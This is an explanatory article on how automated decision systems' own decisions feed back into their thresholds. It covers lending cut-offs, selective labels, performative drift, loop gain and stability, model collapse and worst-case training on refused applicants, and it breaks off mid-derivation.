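# How AI Systems' Decisions Feed Back into Their Own Decision Thresholds

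## How a system's decisions come to set its own threshold

In many automated decision systems, a model gives each case a numerical score. The system takes one action if the score is above a chosen value, called the decision threshold, and another if it is below. Banks use such systems to refuse loans, card companies to block payments, and hospitals to choose patients for follow-up care. Operators usually update both the model and the threshold over time. Recalibration means resetting the threshold using newly collected data, and retraining means refitting the model on data gathered while the previous version was running. Both create a feedback loop, in which past decisions partly determine the new data and the new data influence later decisions.

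### Scores, errors and what they cost

Suppose a lender uses a model to score applicants by their probability of default, and refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. (Commercial credit scores usually run the other way, with high numbers for safe borrowers, but the logic is the same.) A "positive" is a predicted default, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to someone who then defaults is a false negative. Raising the threshold means more loans, fewer false positives and more false negatives. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores perfectly separate borrowers who would repay from those who would default.

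Where to put it depends on what each mistake costs. Write c_FP for the cost of refusing a good customer, c_FN for the cost of a bad loan, and p for the applicant's probability of default. Refusing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Lending costs p × c_FN on average. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: refuse when

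p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is usually cited for this rule and discusses a widely used set of German loan records. The records come with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 5 for making a bad loan, which puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 0.167. An applicant with a 20% chance of default costs the lender 0.8 on average if refused and 1.0 if accepted, so the lender should refuse, even though the applicant would probably repay.

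Elkan also objected that those costs are measured from different baselines, since the 1 is profit forgone and the 5 is money lost. Refusing any applicant leaves the lender's cash unchanged. If the lender measures each outcome from its position before the decision (0 for any refusal, a gain of 1 for a good loan, a loss of 5 for a bad one), the threshold is still 1/6. But the totals differ, so a lender that uses the original costs to compare two years with different mixes of applicants will get the wrong answer.

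The rule also requires p to be a real probability, so the scores must be calibrated. Among all applicants who score 0.2, for example, one in five should default. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that with calibrated scores, an operator can adapt to changed costs just by moving the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) stresses that with badly calibrated scores, a fixed cost threshold does not guarantee the error rates its user expects.

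A threshold found in practice can be far from the theoretical one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses the same German records and the same costs. With the software's default threshold of 0.5, mistakes on held-out applicants had a total cost of 209. A search for the threshold with the lowest cost selected 0.03, which reduced the total to 143. When the developers ran the search on the data used to train the model, it selected 0.25, which they attribute to overfitting. Neither result is close to the theoretical value of 0.167. In practice, a threshold is an estimate, and any flaws in the data affect it.

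### Three ways to set a threshold from data

A lender can apply the cost rule directly to estimated probabilities. The formula contains only costs, but past decisions affect the estimate of p. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes the usual sample for building a credit model as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The good and bad accounts have known outcomes because a lender approved them. Lending to the rejected applicants just to improve the model would cost too much, so the modellers make assumptions about how they would have performed, a procedure known as reject inferencing. In a sample of the minimum size, more than a quarter of the outcomes are guesses. Some lenders skip the formula and search past cases for the threshold that would have cost least, an alternative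 that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes alongside the formula. This search adds a second dependence on past decisions, since the scores already depend on them.

With a quota, the threshold instead depends on how many applicants the lender can approve. Suppose it has money for 6,000 loans and 10,000 people apply. It approves the 6,000 people with the lowest risk scores, and the highest score among them becomes the threshold. Similar limits arise wherever staff can examine only so many flagged cases, and *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adapts the cost threshold to fit them. A quota needs no repayment records to find its threshold, but feedback still affects it, because the scores come from a model fitted to earlier loans and earlier refusals affect who applies. If the people whom the lender tends to refuse stop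 applying, the 60% mark shifts even though nobody's risk has changed.

The third method is to target an error rate. The lender decides that no more than 3% of its loans should go bad and moves the threshold until recent loans meet that target. According to the FDIC chapter, adjusting the cut-off to maintain a targeted loss rate is among the most common responses to a weakening model, and often the easiest. This method has the most direct path from decision to threshold, because the lender sets the new threshold using the record of loans approved under the previous one. If 4% of last year's loans defaulted, the lender tightens the threshold, and next year's default rate will cover only people who met the stricter one.

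The loss rate is the share of borrowers who default, which differs from the false negative rate, the share of would-be defaulters who got loans. The lender can't calculate the false negative rate because it doesn't know how many of the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. For the same reason, it can't count its false positives, the rejected applicants who would have repaid. It therefore sets its threshold using only the defaults it observes.

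In practice, lenders combine these methods. In the FDIC chapter, managers weigh the revenue from a higher approval rate against the cost of the extra bad loans, then monitor both acceptance and loss rates and adjust the cut-off to suit their goals.

### Moving the cut-off without touching the number

Retraining a model can change whom a lender refuses even when the threshold stays the same. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.167, and the retrained model gives every applicant 1.2 times their old score, someone who used to score 0.15 now scores 0.18, so the lender refuses them. On the old scale, the effective threshold has dropped by a sixth, to 0.139. Retraining usually also changes the order of the applicants, so some move from refusal to approval while others move from approval to refusal, and no single threshold on the old scale describes the change.

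Lenders selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored buyers of American mortgages, had relied on the Classic FICO score since the late 1990s. By May 2026 the buyers' regulator had also approved two newer scores, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026), a report commissioned by FICO. One of the two comes from FICO's competitor VantageScore, whose *Delivering a Clear Advantage* compares the borrowers who pass a cut-off of 620 under each system. Those who pass only under VantageScore's own score default at a rate of 6.5%, against 10.1% for those who pass only under Classic FICO. Because VantageScore sells one of the products, its figures are a poor basis for choosing between them, but they do show that a cut-off of 620 selects different people depending on the model behind it.

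The FDIC chapter describes how banks rescale a model's scores so that an existing cut-off keeps matching the same rate of bad accounts, say 1%. The bank can then keep the same quality of customer without changing the cut-off. This is sensible, but the rescaling depends on observed default rates, which come only from approved applicants.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender that keeps its threshold fixed but retrains its model every round. Each new model determines who gets a loan, and so whose repayment the lender can observe before the next round. Retraining and recalibration create the same kind of feedback, because both change which applicants are approved.

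### How a decision gets into the data

Textbook decision theory rules out most of this feedback by assumption. The textbook chapter *Classification* explicitly assumes that nothing the decision-maker does on the basis of a prediction can influence the outcome, but adds that real applications often violate this assumption. A lender's decisions, for example, get into the data by three routes.

- The decision determines which outcomes anyone records: a refused applicant never repays or defaults, so the lender's files hold results only for the people it approved (the problem of selective labels).
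- The decision changes the outcome: a lender that charges risky applicants a higher interest rate makes their payments harder to meet, and some of them default who would have coped with a lower one.
- People change their behaviour in response to the rule: applicants open several lines of credit because it makes them look better on paper, without becoming any more able to repay.

All three examples appear in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, who checked their scheme against 24 earlier papers. Their scheme is finer, sorting loops by the part of the process that the decision feeds back into: who turns up, what those people are like, what the system records about them, how their cases end, or which cases go into the training data. Several loops can run at once in the same bank.

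Each route gives a different reason to doubt the data. When outcomes are missing, the applicants are unchanged and only the record is skewed. When the interest rate has caused defaults, the record may be complete and accurate, but it describes borrowers under that rate and provides little evidence of how they would have done under another. Once applicants have learned to open extra credit lines, the number of credit lines no longer predicts repayment the way it did when the lender built the model.

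The second route can also run in either direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, in which the response to a prediction helps cause the predicted outcome, from self-negating loops, in which the response prevents it. The higher interest rate is the paper's example of a self-fulfilling prediction. A loop would be self-negating if, for example, a lender phoned its riskiest borrowers and helped them plan their payments. If the calls worked, those borrowers would repay, and a model retrained without data on the calls would rate similar people as safe. The lender might then stop calling them.

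A feedback loop does not always do damage. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system (software that picks what to show each user of a platform) with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, users who received no recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced them tended to resemble the users who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each recommendation provided new evidence about what users liked. After 50,000 steps, the error had almost disappeared. Because these are small simulations with hand-picked starting conditions, they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

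### Self-induced and external drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the lender. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on predictions that affect what they predict, classify changes in data by source. External drift would have happened without the system, as when a recession raises defaults whatever model the bank uses. Self-induced drift, which researchers call performative drift, comes from the system's own decisions. It can change the mix of cases, as when people who expect a refusal stop applying, or the link between a person's features and the outcome, as when a higher rate makes borrowers with a given income and history more likely to default than before.

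Most real drift is partly external and partly caused by the deployed model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this by treating the data at each moment as a weighted mixture, in which a share α comes from a source the model does not affect and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining on the latest data keeps up well if the data do not respond too strongly to the model and the external part changes slowly. Their guarantee weakens when the external part changes quickly, because each retrained model fits conditions that have already passed.

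A lender cannot observe α. Suppose its default rate rises from 3% to 4%. The cause could be a weaker economy or the higher interest rates it began charging risky borrowers last year. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes with different causes can look alike in the data but need different responses, as they do here. Charging risky borrowers more at least responds to a real change in risk if the economy is to blame. But if last year's increase caused the defaults, a second increase would add to their cause, and next year's default rate would seem to justify a third.

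The FDIC chapter lists economic changes, demographic shifts and entry into new markets as reasons that cut-offs lose their predictive value, but the list omits the cut-off's effect on the bank's own data. Ten years earlier, the federal regulator of national banks had recommended that banks with a deteriorating model review, among other remedies, how their lending strategies were affecting it (OCC, 1997). Such a review can find that a feedback loop exists. Whether the loop settles down or keeps pushing the threshold in one direction depends on its gain, which is how far the next threshold moves for each unit of error in the current one.

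## What it means for a threshold to drift without limit

"Runaway" is a loose word in writing about feedback loops. It can refer to any of five behaviours of a threshold:

- growth without bound, where the threshold moves ever further away and nothing stops it
- movement to the edge, where it travels to the end of a bounded scale and stays there
- endless cycling, where it swings between values and never settles
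- random wandering, where it moves with no preferred direction and nothing pulls it back
- convergence to a wrong value, where it settles somewhere that the facts do not justify.

Runaway feedback, strictly defined, is a loop that carries a small initial difference to an unjustified extreme. Only growth without bound and movement to the edge fit that definition, but a very simple loop can produce all five.

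### Gain in the simplest loop

Suppose a lender recalibrates every quarter, and that there is one threshold, the equilibrium, that recalibration would leave where it is. Let d(t) be the distance between the threshold and the equilibrium in round t. In the simplest loop, each round multiplies this distance by a constant k, which is the gain:

d(t+1) = k × d(t), and so d(t) = k^t × d(0).

The table starts each loop at a distance of 1.

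| Gain k | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 6.7 |

With a gain of 0.5, the error halves each round. With a gain of 1.1, it grows by a tenth each round and reaches 6.7 times its initial size after 20 rounds. The early rounds look harmless, which fits Fybish and Susnjak's warning that a feedback loop's effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. With a negative gain, recalibration overshoots the equilibrium. At −1 it overshoots by as much as the error it was correcting, so the threshold jumps from one side of the equilibrium to the other indefinitely, and at −1.1 the swings get wider.

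The error therefore shrinks to zero only if k lies between −1 and 1, a condition called contraction in the theory of retraining. An operator can bring a gain below −1 into that range by moving only part of the way to each newly calculated threshold, which engineers call damping. Real loops rarely have a constant gain, so k usually describes behavior near the equilibrium and may be inaccurate further away.

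The threshold's exponential growth can also end at the edge of the scale. If the equilibrium is the lender's cost-based threshold of 0.167, the threshold starts 0.01 above it, and k is 1.1, the formula puts the threshold above 1 in round 47. No default probability exceeds 1, so by then the lender refuses nobody, and raising the threshold further would make no difference.

### Growth that only some quantities can show

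A quantity can grow without limit only if it has no maximum. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) model a user's interest in each item as a number with no maximum. When the user clicks on a recommended item, interest in it rises by a random amount of up to 0.01, and when the user ignores the item, interest falls by a similar amount. They define a feedback loop as interests moving infinitely far from where they started. They show that if the system keeps recommending the same items, adding unbiased random noise to the user's interests does not prevent a feedback loop. In their simulations of 2,000 steps, noise slowed the growth but did not stop it, even when the system picked items at random.

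Forgetting prevents unlimited drift. If interest sometimes resets to a fresh starting value, its expected size has a ceiling. With an average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step, the paper's formula gives a ceiling just under 0.5.

Even without resets, the click rate the platform records would stay between 0% and 100%, because in this model the chance of a click is a logistic (S-shaped) function of interest. An interest of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of a click and an interest of 10 gives 99.995%, so a user's hidden interest can grow forever while the click rate barely changes. The urn models of predictive policing have a similar ceiling, since no district can receive more than 100% of the patrols.

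### Cycling

A gain of exactly −1 would be a coincidence, but a threshold can also cycle because people respond to it in jumps. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove this for a lender that accepts everyone who scores at or above a threshold. Some applicants can pay to raise their scores, and they raise them just enough to be accepted. The others never change theirs.

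Suppose the lender starts with the threshold that is best for honest scores. Strategic applicants just below it raise their scores to reach it, and many of them would not repay, so the retrained threshold moves up. Those who can reach the new threshold raise their scores again. The applicants left just below it never changed their scores, and those above the original threshold are more likely to repay than not. The lender can accept them at a profit, so the next retraining moves the threshold back down, and the cycle repeats.

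The swing is widest when nearly all applicants are strategic, but the cycle disappears if all of them are. In a simulation with 100,000 people, a tiny share of non-strategic applicants was enough to cause large oscillations.

This depends on strategic applicants stopping exactly at the threshold, and Jagadeesan and colleagues doubt that people behave this way. They point out that the distribution of American credit scores from 2003 shows no visible jump at 620, a cut-off lenders commonly used at the time. They also prove that a stable threshold exists again if applicants respond less precisely, so that the data change smoothly with the threshold. The two-value cycle is therefore more useful as a warning about abrupt responses than as a forecast for a real lender.

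A threshold can also keep moving without repeating. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several decision-makers who predict the same outcome, each affecting the data that the others learn from. If they update too aggressively, their models can become chaotic in the mathematical sense.

### Wandering

With a gain of 1, the threshold keeps whatever error it has. Add some random noise in each round, with variance σ², and the errors accumulate:

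d(t+1) = d(t) + noise, and so the variance of d(t) is t × σ² if the threshold starts at the equilibrium.

If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.005, the threshold's standard deviation is 0.05 after 100 rounds and keeps growing. With a gain k of 0.5 and the same noise, each round would remove half of the old error, so the variance would level off at σ² / (1 − k²), or 1.33σ².

The best-studied case comes from generative models, which produce new data resembling the data they were trained on. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyzes a chain of these models, each trained on the output of the one before. In the simplest example, each model draws n values from a normal distribution with its own mean and a standard deviation of 1, and the average of those values becomes the next model's mean. Each round adds 1/n to the variance of the estimated mean.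 With n at 100, the standard deviation of that estimate rises from 0.1 in the first round to 1.0 in the hundredth, when the error is typically as large as the spread of the original data. Larger samples slow the drift, and if the sample starts at n and doubles every round, the total variance never exceeds 2/n.

In a second example from Xu and colleagues, the chain re-estimates the variance of a normal distribution in each round, using samples of fixed size. The average squared error grows without limit, but this doesn't describe a typical run. The probability that the estimated variance is close to zero approaches 100%, so almost every chain collapses, and a few enormous errors make the average grow.

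An estimate stops drifting if something keeps correcting it towards the truth. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a chain that keeps all its old data and adds a mixture of real and generated data in each round. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth with any fixed share of real data, however small. But convergence becomes very slow when generated data make up nearly all of each batch.

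Some threshold rules have this pull built in. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a monitor that raises its threshold slightly after every alarm and lowers it by a smaller amount after every quiet case, so that the long-run alarm rate matches a target α. The gain is approximately 1 − ηφ, where η is the step size and φ is the density of scores at the equilibrium threshold. For standard normal scores, a 1% target and a step size of 0.05, the gain is 0.9987 per case. The monitor needs about 520 cases to halve an error in its threshold, but the threshold's fluctuations stay bounded, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

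Even this threshold can drift without limit if the incoming scores do. Suppose the scores rise steadily by 0.0001 per case. After 100,000 cases the threshold is about 10 units higher, and the alarm rate has been about 1.2% instead of 1%. The gain is still below 1 and the threshold stays close to its equilibrium, but the rising scores have moved that equilibrium. A large change in a threshold is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop.

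### Settling in the wrong place

An equilibrium is only the point where the loop comes to rest, and it may not be where the threshold ought to be. Measure d from the correct threshold instead, and suppose flawed data push each recalibration off by a constant amount b:

d(t+1) = k × d(t) + b, which comes to rest at d = b / (1 − k) if k lies between −1 and 1.

If b is 0.01, the threshold settles 0.02 away from its correct value when the loop's gain is 0.5, and 0.1 away when the gain is 0.9. An operator who checks only whether the threshold has stopped moving would approve of both. With a gain of 1, the threshold never settles and moves by 0.01 every round.

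Pagan and colleagues produced this behaviour in another version of their recommender simulation. Recommending an item raised a user's probability of clicking on it by 20%, and withholding it lowered that probability by 20%. The model started without bias, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions had settled roughly 0.2 above one group's true interest and 0.2 below the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicted clicks quite well, but its own recommendations had caused some of them.

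### A detector that learns from what it passed

An invented example combines several of these behaviours. A fraud detector gives each transaction a suspicion score, passes those below its threshold and flags the rest. Flagged transactions may be fraudulent, so the designer treats only the passed ones as normal. Each round, the detector resets its threshold to the 99th percentile of the scores it passed in the previous round. The mix of incoming transactions never changes.

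In round 1 the detector has no earlier decisions, so it sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of all cases and passes 99% of them. In round 2 it passes 99% of that 99%, or 98.01%. In round n it passes 0.99^n of all cases.

| Round | Share passed | Share flagged | Threshold, if scores are standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.33 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 1.31 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
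| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | −0.34 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% | −2.48 |

By round 100 the detector flags 63% of the transactions, although nothing about them has changed. The share flagged never rises by more than one percentage point per round, so no single step looks alarming. Auditing a random sample of all incoming cases would reveal the problem, but auditing only the cases the detector passed cannot.

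Whether this threshold drifts without limit depends on whether the scores have a minimum. Normally distributed scores have none, so the threshold falls without limit. If the scores were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold would be 0.99^n, which approaches 0. In both cases, the share flagged approaches 100%. Each round multiplies the share passed by 0.99, so measured by that share, the loop has a gain below 1 and converges smoothly to an equilibrium at which the detector passes nothing. With 1,000 transactions per round, the expected number passed would fall below one by round 688, and the detector would soon have no data from which to set a threshold.

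The choice of reference data causes the drift. Atarmla's monitor can have the same 1% target and keep its threshold near 2.33, because it updates on every incoming case, including those that set off an alarm.

Repeated trimming does not always empty the sample, either. The astronomy paper *Modeling Dust and Starlight in Galaxies Observed by Spitzer and Herschel* (2012) describes a procedure that repeatedly discards points lying more than κ standard deviations from the rest. It settles on a non-empty set only if κ exceeds √3, about 1.73, because a narrow slice of almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat, and the ends of a flat distribution lie √3 standard deviations from its mean. With a wider cut-off, there is eventually nothing left to remove, whereas the 99th-percentile rule removes 1% whatever the shape. On real images the procedure typically settled in 20 to 250 steps. For normally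 distributed noise, the surviving points had only 0.42 times the original spread, so the procedure converged to a wrong value, but the astronomers knew the factor and could correct for it.

### Why the sign of the feedback matters less than stability

Engineers call feedback positive if it amplifies the effect of an input and negative if it reduces it. Other writers use the same words to mean desirable and undesirable. For example, Pagan and colleagues cite work that calls a loop negative because imprisonment reduces people's access to finance and so leads to more reoffending. An engineer would call that loop positive.

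They argue that stability is the more useful test. A stable system converges to a predictable equilibrium, while an unstable one oscillates or grows without limit. Negative feedback can be unstable, as with the gain of −1.1, where each recalibration overcorrects the error. A system with positive feedback can still be stable if part of it saturates, as the lender's threshold does once no applicant can score above it.

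They overstate the case when they write that in linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, positive feedback guarantees instability. The linear loop with a gain of 0.5 amplifies a constant push of 0.01 into a displacement of 0.02 and settles there. Positive feedback makes this loop unstable only when the gain reaches 1. This correction helps their argument, because it shows that the sign of the feedback is an unreliable guide to stability even in the simplest systems.

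A stable result can still be bad, and Pagan and colleagues also ask whether the final state is desirable. In one of their simulations, recommendations changed users' interests. Users whose interest started above 0.5 became more interested and those below became less so, until the population had polarised and stopped changing. They class this as a stable equilibrium, and a detector that flags every transaction would also count as one. Drift without limit is only one kind of instability, and many of the worst outcomes are bounded.

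### The hidden feedback loop model

A feedback loop can change the whole distribution of a model's errors as well as its threshold, which is a single number. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies what happens to this distribution when a model's predictions are repeatedly added to its training data. The errors at step t have probability density f_t. Training the model, making predictions and mixing them into the data turns f_t into f_(t+1). This transformation may be random and may differ from step to step.

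Their main theorem assumes that the errors fit under an envelope. For errors that are single numbers, there must be a fixed function g with a finite area under it, and a sequence of positive factors ψ_t, such that

f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t × |g(ψ_t × x)| for every x and t.

A larger ψ_t makes the envelope taller and narrower. If ψ_t grows to infinity, all the errors concentrate at zero, and their distribution approaches a delta function. If ψ_t shrinks to zero, the errors spread out until any fixed interval contains almost none of them. Veprikov and colleagues call this limit the "zero distribution" and compare it to a normal distribution with infinite variance.

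In the special case where each step only stretches or shrinks the errors, and always in the same way, they prove that ψ_t must equal a^t for some constant a. Each step then multiplies the size of the errors by 1/a, which plays the role of the gain k. The errors shrink toward zero if 1/a is below 1, spread without limit if it is above 1, and stay the same size if it is exactly 1.

They tested the theory with linear regression models on two synthetic data sets of 2,000 cases each. At each step, with probability p, they replaced a case's true outcome with the model's prediction plus noise. A second setting, s, set the variance of that noise as a multiple of the variance of the model's recent errors.

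- When every new outcome came from the model (p = 1) and there was no noise (s = 0), the errors shrank towards zero.
- With p = 1 and s = 3, the errors kept spreading.
- With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the distribution of errors hardly changed.

A rough calculation explains all three results. If retraining adds no error, the next error variance is about p × s times the current one, plus (1 − p) times the original one. The gain on the variance is p × s, which is 0, 3 and 0.09 in the three cases. In the last case, the variance settles at 0.9 / 0.91, or about 99%, of its original value, because nine in ten outcomes are still real.

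This middle case limits what an operator can learn from the theorem. The theorem describes what follows if ψ_t goes to infinity or to zero, but in a given loop ψ_t may do neither, and Veprikov and colleagues leave constructing the envelope to future work. They also acknowledge that real users change how closely they follow predictions, whereas their simulations hold this constant. The simulations ran for at most 30,000 steps, so their results can be consistent with a claim about infinity but cannot establish it.

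The errors can spread without limit only because a regression model can predict a number of any size. If the scores are probabilities, every error lies between −1 and 1, so the zero distribution is impossible. The errors of a lender's model could still grow to the ends of that range.

The opposite limit can mislead more easily, because vanishing errors look like success. Errors here are the differences between predictions and recorded outcomes, and when p = 1 and s = 0, the recorded outcomes are the model's own predictions. A model that overvalued every house by 10% would have no error on such data. To discover the mistake, its operator would need outcomes that the model had not influenced.

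## When only some outcomes are recorded

A lender seldom has such outcomes, because its own decisions determine who gets the chance to repay. Research on this problem usually gives the high scores to safe borrowers, the reverse of a default probability. The lender then accepts anyone whose score reaches the threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer loans. Write f(x) for the score of an applicant with features x (income, credit history and so on) and τ for the threshold. The lender knows x for everyone who applies, but it learns whether an applicant repays only if

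f(x) ≥ τ.

Outcomes recorded under such a rule are called selective labels, a term from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers studied the problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that diagnose heart emergencies from ECGs, cites work from 1983 on verification bias, which arises when doctors establish a diagnosis only for the patients they choose to test. Police data are similarly selective because officers mostly record crime where they patrol.

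An outcome can be missing because nobody measured it or because it never happened. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a hospital could still recover some of its missing outcomes through later tests. A refused loan is neither repaid nor defaulted on, so a lender has to make the loan to get an outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) handles both cases with the same mathematics, despite this practical difference.

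### Why only one kind of mistake gets corrected

Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of its borrowers repay, and its model is wrong about two groups. The model predicts that 80% of recent graduates will repay, when the true figure is 60%, and that 60% of freelancers will repay, when the true figure is 80%. The lender accepts the graduates, sees the defaults and refuses graduates after the next retraining. It refuses the freelancers from the start, so it never records whether they would have repaid, and its estimate for them can stay at 60% for as long as it keeps using the same threshold.

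Even a model that starts with no bias will drift towards refusal in this way. If a group that deserves credit has a bad year, its estimated creditworthiness falls below the threshold, and the lender stops collecting the data that would have raised it again. An overestimate after a lucky year doesn't last, because the lender keeps lending to the group and the next year's defaults correct it.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, call an update "non-exploring" if it never accepts anyone whom the previous rule would have refused. They prove that a lender never reaches the best rule if it starts with a stricter one and every update is non-exploring. Some learning algorithms update their rule only when it makes errors on the training data, so they stop updating once the rule fits the accepted cases perfectly.

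Many models do extrapolate below the threshold, however, and sometimes correctly. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid and starts with a cautious cut-off on the FICO scale. They drew 10,000 applicants for each starting cut-off between 500 and 800 and fitted a logistic regression to the repayment data. Banks that started at 650 or higher learned rules that were essentially useless, and more data would not have helped. Some banks with lower starting cut-offs learned rules close to the best possible. The impossibility result therefore depends on how the model extrapolates to scores below the cut-off, and a lender can't check from its own records whether that extrapolation is right.

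### What accepted cases reveal about everyone else

Estimates based only on accepted cases are too optimistic about the population. Suppose the scores of people who would repay a loan follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lender's threshold is 7. The people in this group whom the lender accepts have an average score of about 7.8. If the lender takes 7.8 as the average for everyone who would repay, it will set its next threshold too high.

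Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) prove in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* that this error persists. In their model, the lender estimates one unknown parameter, such as the median score, for people who would repay and another for people who would default. If it learns only from those it accepts, both estimates stay too high on average, even in the long run. If it also accepts some people below the threshold at random, both estimates converge to the true values. A lender that knew the exact shape of the distribution could correct for the cut-off without random acceptances, but it cannot observe the shape below the threshold.

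More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Two of the same researchers had earlier derived an error bound for such data, in work with Ali Payani. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, consider a lender that starts with a small representative sample and then adds only accepted cases. They bound the probability that the estimated distribution of scores is off by η or more at any point. The bound has two parts. The part for scores above the threshold shrinks exponentially as accepted cases arrive. If the early sample happens to have the right share of cases below the threshold, the other part is

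2 × exp(−2mη² / α²),

where m is the number of early cases below the threshold and α is the share of the population there. The number of new cases doesn't appear in it. The same logic applies to a repayment rate: if the lender has 100 old records from below the threshold and half of those borrowers repaid, the standard error of that rate is 5 percentage points, and it will still be 5 points after a million new loans above the threshold.

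The usual statistical guarantees don't account for this because they assume every new case is a random draw from the population. In a simulation with 100 initial cases and 50,000 arrivals, three of four standard bounds fell below the model's true error. The fourth was still valid but very loose, and the researchers expect it to fail too as more cases arrive.

Tests of a model's fairness have the same weakness. A lender might compare how often it accepts creditworthy people in two groups, but it can only identify creditworthy people among those it accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that a disparity measured this way is the wrong target for training. Comparing each group's overall acceptance rate avoids this problem because it doesn't require outcomes.

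### A population that never changes

Valdrighi and colleagues use a small example to show how badly retraining on accepted cases can go wrong. All of the applicants would repay, and 90% have x = −1 while 10% have x = 1. Nobody reacts to the model, so the missing outcomes are the only source of feedback.

The model has one parameter, θ, which can take any value from 0 to some maximum B. An applicant's score is θx, and the lender accepts scores of 0 or more. A logistic function σ converts scores into predicted probabilities of repayment, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average log loss. For someone who repays, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability.

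1. If the lender could see every outcome, the average loss would be 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 when θ is at least 0, the loss always rises with θ and the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then scores 0, and the lender accepts them all.
2. Now suppose the lender deploys a model with any positive θ. The majority type scores −θ, and the lender refuses it. The minority type scores θ, gets loans and repays.
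3. The lender retrains on the accepted cases. The loss on these is just log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so training selects θ = B.
4. The new model refuses the same 90% of applicants, so the next round selects B again.

The correct update is 0 but the actual update is B, so the two are as far apart as parameters can be. With B = 5, the model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for the majority, all of whom would repay. Its average loss is 0.007 on the accepted cases but 4.51 on the whole population, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. The lender would see almost no error and no defaults.

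This is runaway feedback in the strict sense. A lender that starts at exactly θ = 0 stays there, while one that starts at 0.001 reaches B in a single round. The example is deliberately extreme, and it proves that the gap between the two updates can be as large as the range of the parameter, not that it usually is. The model is also too simple to predict high repayment for both types at once. A more flexible model could do that, but the accepted cases would provide no evidence about whether it should.

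### Assuming the worst about missing outcomes

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeps the refused applicants in the training data. Their features are known even though their outcomes are not. Suppose the lender can at least say that a refused applicant's probability of repayment, α, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay and ℓ₀ its loss if the applicant would default. The expected loss is

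ℓ₀ + α × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀),

which is a straight line in α, so its highest value must be at l or u. Training uses a smoothed version of this worst case for refused applicants and the ordinary loss for accepted ones.

Limits of 0 and 1 are always valid. The lender can narrow them by assuming that similar people have similar chances of repaying, so that α changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If L is 0.15 and accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 60% of the time, then a refused applicant one unit away has between a 45% and a 75% chance of repaying. The limits tighten as the lender accepts more applicants of different kinds.

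What this buys is a bounded error. Suppose that retraining with every label would shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor of η or better each round, with η below 1. (The standard theorem on retraining gives conditions for this.) If the worst-case update never differs from the full-label update by more than κ, then after t rounds

distance ≤ η^t × initial distance + κ × (1 − η^t) / (1 − η).

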